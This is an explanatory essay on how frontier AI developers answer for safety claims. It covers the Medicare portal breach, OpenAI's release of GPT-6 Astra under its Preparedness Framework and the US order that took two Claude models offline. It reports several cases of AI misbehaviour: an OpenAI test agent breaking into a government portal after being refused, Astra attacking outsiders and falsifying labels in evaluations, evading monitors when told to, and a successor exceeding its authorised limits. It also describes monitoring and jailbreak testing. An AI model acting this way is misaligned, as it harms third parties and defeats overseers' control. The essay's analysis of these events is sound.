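# Who AI developers answer to for their safety claims: company authority and state authority

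## What a safety claim is, and what it means to answer for one

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, or ones close to them. They are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and a handful of others. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon, and write the rules for how to respond to the results. A company usually publishes these rules as a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities it looks for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Its own staff then judge whether a new model satisfies the framework. California and the European Union have begun to bind developers to such plans by law. Elsewhere, governments mostly depend on what companies choose to tell them.

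A safety claim is a developer's statement about what its model can do, how well its safeguards work, what precautions it will take, or how safe the product is. People tend to treat these as the same kind of claim, although an outsider would have to check each in a different way.

### Four kinds of claim

Capability claims are about what a model can do. A developer making one usually reports whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company's framework calls for stronger precautions. OpenAI made such a claim in September 2026, in its post *Path to Astra*, when it rated its new model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber abilities and then released it under its own rules. Developers usually make capability claims in the system card, the report they publish with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. To check a claim, an outsider has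 to repeat the tests or design better ones, which requires access to the model and often to a version with the safeguards switched off.

System cards also include claims about safeguards, such as that the model refuses certain requests or resists jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Failed attacks can't prove a claim like this, however many there are, because a single counterexample could still refute it. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, made a claim about safeguards to an Australian parliamentary committee in October 2026. He said the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one of them interacts with the internet in an unforeseen way.

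"We will test before release" is a claim about process, usually made in a company's safety framework. Such claims should be the easiest to check because they are promises about the company's own conduct, though unclear wording can make that difficult. In September 2026 an adviser to an Australian minister, summarising press reports, noted that OpenAI had promised to publish security incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. The adviser asked whether a break-in at an Australian agency fell into either category. The agency's head of information security agreed that this would be good to know and said he would contact OpenAI. Their exchange, included in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, shows that the promise set exact deadlines without making clear which incidents they covered.

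Other safety claims are about the product, such as "safe for teenagers." They appear in advertising and on sales pages, and they seldom come with a test or threshold that would give "safe" a fixed meaning. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, gave the Australian committee a more careful claim, about how his company's models had behaved in use. He said Anthropic had gone through hundreds of millions of conversation records and had found no intrusions into Australian sites like those by OpenAI's agents. Because this claim describes the search behind it, a reader can ask what the search would have missed.

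Any of these claims can also appear in an investor document, which describes a company's prospects and risks to potential investors. Where a claim appears changes who can object to it. A sentence about safeguards in an advertisement is a matter for consumer protection authorities. The same sentence in a share prospectus falls under the law on misleading investors, and in a system card it may fall under no specific law, depending on the country.

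### Accountability, and what it is not

A developer can publish a safety claim without having to answer for it. Mark Bovens's article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), offers a useful definition of accountability. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could apply to real cases. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

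A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, more doubtfully, an interest group. It need not be the actor's superior, since courts judge people who never worked for them. The obligation to appear can be formal or informal, and an organisation can impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit. Bovens is stricter about consequences. He holds that an actor is being held to account, and not merely handing over information, only if a sanction is possible, whether or not it is used. But he counts damage to a reputation as a sanction, and the consequence may come from a body other than the forum that asked the questions, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it.

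Transparency alone does not make a developer accountable. Bovens writes that open records may give a forum what it needs, but that transparency does not in itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A system card can run to hundreds of pages and be entirely honest, yet still not amount to an account if nobody has the standing to ask the developer why it left out a test. Bovens has similar doubts about answering to "the public at large", because the public often has no means of judging or sanctioning.

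Liability is the legal duty to bear a cost or a penalty for harm. In Bovens's scheme, the possible consequences include fines, civil remedies and criminal penalties, so liability can be the last part of an accountability relationship but not all of it. Either can also occur without the other. A company can pay a settlement without explaining its conduct, and its executives can answer questions at length from a legislature that has no power to make them pay.

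Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Control directs conduct in advance through orders, licences and budgets, and a government can use all of these without asking for a justification. Accountability concerns what an actor has already done, although an actor who expects to face questions will often behave differently beforehand.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows how these elements can be present at one moment and absent at another. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was running an internal test of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching public spending on medicines. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal that the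 agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal also refused some of its requests. The agent then chose to "scale the fence", as the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, put it (quoted in Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

OpenAI later described the method in an email to the agency. The model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

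OpenAI's security team had logged the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of agent runs. The company told Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws. Staff saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard about the breach on 19 September, and he made it public on 24 September, Australian time.

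From August to 10 September, OpenAI had something to explain, but no forum could hear the explanation because nobody outside the company knew about the breach. OpenAI had no obligation to tell anyone. It and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report in The Standard. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as attributing the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That may well be true, but during those weeks no one outside the company could ask whether it needed a month.

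The email of 10 September is harder to classify. It described fairly exactly what the model had done, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Yet Bovens requires an account directed at a specific forum, and a mailbox that staff check once a day is a poor substitute for one. Albanese objected to the manner of the notice as much as to its lateness. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), another Reuters report, says he conveyed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. His own government also contributed to the delay. His office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI had not recorded the breach for about the first 54 days, then knew of it for another 29 without telling the government, which took the last nine to inform his office.

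The documents also show that a forum may have its own reasons for keeping quiet. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. These messages became public on 23 November, when the minister responsible for the agency tabled almost 100 pages of them after a request from a senator, Fatima Payman. In that exchange the government was the actor, answering to parliament as the forum.

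Most of the elements were present on 6 October, when Kwon flew in from the United States to appear before parliament's joint select committee on AI. He gave reasons and took questions, and the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, gave her judgement, calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon admitted the company's response "was not good enough" and said it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This concession matters more for accountability than the apology, since the committee may have been able to examine the case only because the company had reported it.

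The committee also had a limited view of the facts. Services Australia searched its own logs for activity beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done elsewhere and was working through about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Kwon said the company had found no incidents involving Australian sites beyond those already public, but the committee had no comparable means of checking this.

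The hearing was weakest on consequences. A select committee can criticise and recommend, but it does not impose fines. On Bovens's broad reading, the bad publicity and the prospect of new legislation are just enough to make the hearing a case of accountability. No formal sanctions have followed. The government had set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the breach was a crime, and Marles said that it "definitely" raised that question. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news article, reports that the federal police later told the parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It adds that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The article also describes the agent as having broken no current law, but the government has published no finding on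 that point. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because no law was broken, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

That exchange took place on 10 November, when Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident but did not publish the review. He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies. But Recommendation 3, as quoted in a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published document creates no new duty. The duty would come from legislation that the government plans to introduce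 in 2027.

If parliament passes the legislation ministers have described, it would supply several elements that were missing in 2026. Companies would have to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. The country's AI Safety Institute would assess models independently, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that failed to report or refused assessment. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct that its company failed to take reasonable steps to stop.

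That offence addresses what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell whom to blame. The problem is worse with an AI agent, because perhaps no employee intended the intrusion or even knew of it. Under the proposed offence, a prosecutor would presumably not have to find an employee who did.

### Three tests of "quasi-governmental"

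In the Medicare episode, a company answered somewhat late to a government. People who call AI developers quasi-governmental also mean that the companies themselves do some of what governments do. Whether they should is a separate, heated dispute. The description may or may not fit, depending on which of three tests one applies.

Under the test of function, a private body is quasi-governmental if it makes rules for people outside it, applies them to particular cases and enforces them. Developers meet this test fairly easily, since they publish usage policies, screen requests with automated filters, suspend the accounts of people who break the rules, and decide which customers may use a model's more dangerous abilities. Shopping malls and football leagues also meet it, on a smaller scale, so the test needs some measure of how much depends on the rules.

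The legal scholar Frank Pasquale described this sort of power in a 2017 essay on Amazon, *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*. In his account, a state governs a territory, while a functional sovereign governs an activity wherever it takes place. Amazon settles disputes between buyers and sellers that might otherwise go to court, and Airbnb regulates room rentals, which city housing officials used to do.

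Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, looked instead at relations between companies and states. His 2021 article *The Technopolar Moment* describes a world in which large technology companies are centres of power alongside countries. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) summarises the thesis as the view that such firms are a new kind of geopolitical actor, whose quasi-sovereign power comes from digital infrastructure, government by algorithm and dominance of markets across borders. Singh and Reuel themselves stress that states and AI companies often strengthen each other, for instance when a government subsidises a developer and the developer supplies surveillance or military tools. The usual historical comparison is with the East India Company, which controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review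 essay in international law, grants that today's companies lack economic or military power on that scale, but suggests that their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

Legal status is a much narrower test. In the United States, constitutional guarantees such as free speech and due process restrain the government, and they restrain a private company only when its conduct counts as the government's own, which lawyers call state action. The classic case is *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). A shipbuilding company owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including the streets and pavements. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature near the post office without the company's permission, and the state convicted her of trespass. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that the town worked like any other, and that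 owning its streets did not entitle the company to suspend freedom of the press and religion there.

Courts have since kept *Marsh* within tight limits. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had designated a private non-profit to run public-access television channels, which had to carry programmes from members of the public. Two producers made a film critical of the non-profit, which later suspended them, and they sued under the First Amendment. They lost 5–4. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that running such channels, unlike running elections, is not a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, and that opening a forum for other people's speech does not make its owner a state actor. The dissenters thought the city had a property interest in the channels and had contracted out its own duties, so the contractor took on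 the city's constitutional obligations too.

On the majority's reasoning, an AI developer is almost certainly a private party, because governments have never had a monopoly on offering software or deciding who may use it. A customer whom OpenAI or Anthropic cuts off can therefore dispute the contract but has no constitutional right against the company. Under *Halleck*, a private body may also count as a state actor when the government compels it to do something or acts jointly with it. Those routes seem likelier for a developer that takes orders from a government or works closely with one.

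The last test is whether the people under a company's power can leave or contest its decisions, regardless of legal form. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's rules can switch to a competitor, at least while there are competitors of similar quality. Leaving is harder for someone who works in a town their employer owns, which is part of why Chickasaw resembled a government. In the Medicare case, Services Australia was affected as the owner of a website, not as a customer, so it had no subscription to cancel. It also had no appeals procedure to use. A week after OpenAI's email, Australia's signals intelligence agency helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco, set for five days later.

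## OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra under its own rules

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three weeks before Australians learned of the Medicare breach. It was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cyber abilities. OpenAI had written the definition of Critical, run most of the tests, decided its own precautions were good enough, and chosen who would get the model's strongest functions. It did this under its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which date from December 2023 and reached their second version in April 2025.

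### How the Preparedness Framework works

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). To qualify, an ability must be measurable and must plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must not have been possible with the tools of 2021.

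These criteria leave out a good deal. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would instead handle the problem through usage policies and investigations. That division may be reasonable, but it also shows that OpenAI can shorten the list of dangers it has to test for. OpenAI puts some other abilities, such as deliberately underperforming on safety tests, in a lower tier, for which it promises research but has set no thresholds.

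Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by automating cyberattacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Such a model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never means to release it, because someone could steal it or it could do damage by itself.

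The rules for Critical models were unfinished, however. Version 2 describes at length the safeguards and security controls that a High model might need. For a Critical model, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level.

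Decisions begin with automated tests. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, and staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The group can weigh other evidence against the scores or ask for a deeper study. If it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

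The advisory group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including how much of the remaining risk to accept. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without consulting them. A committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the test results. Amendments to the framework go through the same process as decisions under it, so the executives it is supposed to restrain can also change it, unless the board steps in.

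### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, and promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test it.

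Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. For a Critical model, the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI could defend the milder course because it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and under the framework a model that is only forecast to reach that level needs additional safeguards. A more cautious reader could have concluded from the same document that all work on Astra should stop until the tests were conclusive, and nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide which reading was right.

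On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and many smaller jobs were still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

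OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident of July, not to the Preparedness Framework. In that incident, the company's agents broke into another firm's systems during a test, though Astra was not involved. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were more than a reaction to the breach. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but two weeks later it approved Astra under that framework.

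OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and designated Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but staff suspected some of those flaws had appeared in its training. They built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and during that test Astra used two others that had been unknown until then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes trials in which experts supervised the model but gave it no hints. Astra broke through a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version.

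In the post announcing the Critical rating, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The public therefore learned of the rating and OpenAI's reason for going ahead on the same day. The post lists many precautions, including stronger refusals and software that can stop a task midway. But it does not set out the general Critical standard that the framework calls for, so readers cannot tell which of these precautions the next Critical model must have.

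OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed, but OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for vetted security professionals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration attack that defenders use to confirm a flaw is real) under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

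OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the model after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

### Who could have objected

OpenAI made rules, judged cases, enforced its decisions and granted access, sometimes doing two of these in one announcement. Outsiders had few chances to object, and most of those came after OpenAI had acted.

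| What OpenAI did | Kind of act | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Revised the framework in April 2025 and announced another revision in August 2026 | Making a rule | Offer advice or criticise |
| Found that it could not rule out Critical abilities, 7 August | Judging a case | Criticise once OpenAI had announced it |
| Paused work below its new security requirements, August | Enforcing | Criticise; staff could report violations internally |
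| Restarted its largest training run, 28 August | Lifting its own restriction | Criticise after 1 September, when OpenAI disclosed it |
| Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient, 1 September | Judging a case | Testers could report problems to OpenAI; federal officials could raise concerns in a voluntary review |
| Released Astra and reserved its strongest cyber functions, 3 September | Granting access | Apply for more access or complain to OpenAI |
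| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Enforcing | Criticise after the news came out |

The federal review could have been the most important check on the list, but it is hard to know what it involved. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that the review was voluntary and that the government had not published the details. California and the European Union did impose legal duties on frontier developers, and OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document in May on how its practices fit those rules, which a later section discusses.

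Most of these acts concern OpenAI's own conduct, and many companies have internal safety rules without being compared to governments. Granting access, however, governs what other people can do. A security researcher who wants to confirm a flaw in a hospital's software may need functions that OpenAI reserves for approved users, and OpenAI decides who counts as a legitimate defender. This is close to a licensing system, except that a public licensing authority would normally have to give reasons and face appeals. The Preparedness Framework provides no independent body to which a rejected applicant can appeal.

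### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let several organisations test Astra before release and summarised their findings in the system card. The findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, are the hardest to reconcile with the company's own results.

The institute tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment by putting it in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests. In these simulations, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to Astra's actions, so it could not harm real systems. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. For example, it tried to slip harmful code into open-source projects and used fake identities to deceive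 their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

OpenAI had run a test with a similar purpose, using decoy systems that a model could attack to avoid solving its assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In the system card, OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaved as intended more reliably. The institute's result doesn't refute this, since the two tests put the model in different situations, but it does show that Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's test was a poor guide to its behavior in another. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to acknowledge that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

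The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave a higher figure from the institute's 28 September report. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The drop from 60 runs to 2 suggests that the rate depends heavily on the set-up. Some of the gap between the models may also come from Astra's greater skill, because the figure counts completed attacks, but the gap still casts some doubt on the claim that Astra is better behaved than Sol.

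The institute was careful about what its simulations could prove, because Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be fake, sometimes because it had spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute did not find this possibility reassuring, because models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions in real incidents. It was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card.

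Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo advised against reading much into low rates of misbehaviour, because it had little time and Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested (in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at another).

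The security firm Irregular found Astra much stronger than Sol at cyber tasks, solving 86 of 226 challenges to Sol's 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the company rated its cyber abilities Critical. OpenAI therefore reached a more alarming conclusion than Irregular's results alone would have supported, to its own disadvantage. This is evidence against the suspicion that a company judging its own model will always lean towards the convenient answer.

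OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to check. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but the card does not name them in its account of their work. The full Safeguards Report, which informed the decision to release, remains internal because, OpenAI says, some of the details would help attackers. This is a good reason to keep the report from the public, but not from a government body that can keep secrets. Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed with the recommendation.

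OpenAI volunteered that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. It also wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond "a limit" unless it had new ways to show that a model is well aligned, but did not say what that limit was.

OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach when it published its posts of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September. The posts discuss at length how OpenAI contains its agents, but none of them mentions the breach, so anyone weighing the argument at the time lacked a relevant example of containment failing.

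### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

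The argument for such a condition is that if rivals are close behind, a developer that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer, since the others will build similar models anyway and may take less care. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), which conveys the main criticism. A promise to stop matters most in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to carry on, and the new condition removes the promise in that situation. The developer also amended the rule that bound it at a time when keeping the rule might have begun to hurt its business.

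OpenAI's framework has had its own escape clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are fairly demanding on paper, and outsiders would at least learn of the change, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. It did not invoke the clause in *Path to Astra* or the safety overview.

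In August, four days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said it did not need one for its most capable models, provided it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been more cautious in public. Both companies may have been right, because their models and safeguards differed. But each decided under its own policy, and outsiders had no common standard for comparing the decisions.

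### Whether self-written rules restrain anyone

Critics usually complain that safety frameworks refer only to themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an AI Lab Watch blog post about version 2, objected that the framework lacked accountability and that its requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk was almost meaningless, because any level of danger would be acceptable once the risk was sufficiently small. The Astra decisions largely support these criticisms. OpenAI found its safeguards sufficient, which meant only that its leadership was prepared to accept them on the advice of a group it had appointed.

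Defenders of the frameworks can answer that OpenAI did slow down. It delayed Astra, held back its largest training run until 28 August and gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. OpenAI said the new security work had come at "great cost". Rules with no force would be unlikely to cause such delays while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

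The delays show that OpenAI was willing to make sacrifices for safety, but the evidence that its framework made it do so is weaker. The two-week training pause followed a break-in. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly exceeded its authority, and the framework has no capability threshold for that, although it lists reliably following instructions as a possible safeguard for a dangerous model. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, pointed to another influence, telling Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Freedman thought that how long the restraint lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from the inside.

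The framework probably had some effect on Astra. It gave staff a definition of Critical that they had to apply before they knew which model would meet it, and once OpenAI had announced that Astra might qualify, carrying on as before would have been embarrassing. It also gave critics a text to quote, including the word "halt". In Bovens's terms, this exposes the company to a loss of reputation if it strays too far from that text.

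A clearer test would be a case in which OpenAI's leaders wanted to release a model and the framework prevented it. If that has happened, the record is in the Safety Advisory Group's files. The closest public case is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release OpenAI abandoned after seeing the test results. Under the framework, though, OpenAI could reschedule the release without asking anyone outside the company.

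## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

OpenAI decided for itself when Astra was ready, but the US government had already restricted who could use another developer's models. In June 2026, nearly three months before Astra's release, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

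### The launch and the letter

Anthropic had unveiled its first Mythos model in April, saying the model's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. It gave the model to 12 launch partners and then to about 40 more American companies so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor model. Fable 5, the public version, had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which went only to approved partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Fable passed requests about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, to an older model.

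Anthropic made strong claims for these safeguards and restated them three days later in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic said the tests showed they were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. But Anthropic had also warned at the launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible with every model on the market, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. A single narrow jailbreak would therefore not contradict its claims.

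A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic went further and claimed "explicit approval". In the same article, officials complained that the company had failed to honour an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release.

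Anthropic and US officials already disagreed about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecoms firm's access when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

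On Thursday 11 June, senior officials learned that researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 pm that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

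The letter is dated 12 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy. Anthropic recorded receiving it at 5.21 pm Eastern time that day and had taken both models offline by about 10 pm. By then it was already 13 June in Europe, which may explain why some reports, such as Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Halts Advanced AI Model Access Amid Government Directive*, give that date for the letter.

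### How using a model can count as an export

Export controls require American companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls. Under its "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents but applies to, for example, a Canadian working at Anthropic on a visa, so the order covered some of the company's own researchers. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these researchers could have included people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

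The order was an "is informed" letter, which the bureau can use to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. The bureau does not have to consult the public first. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

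He cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk of it reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

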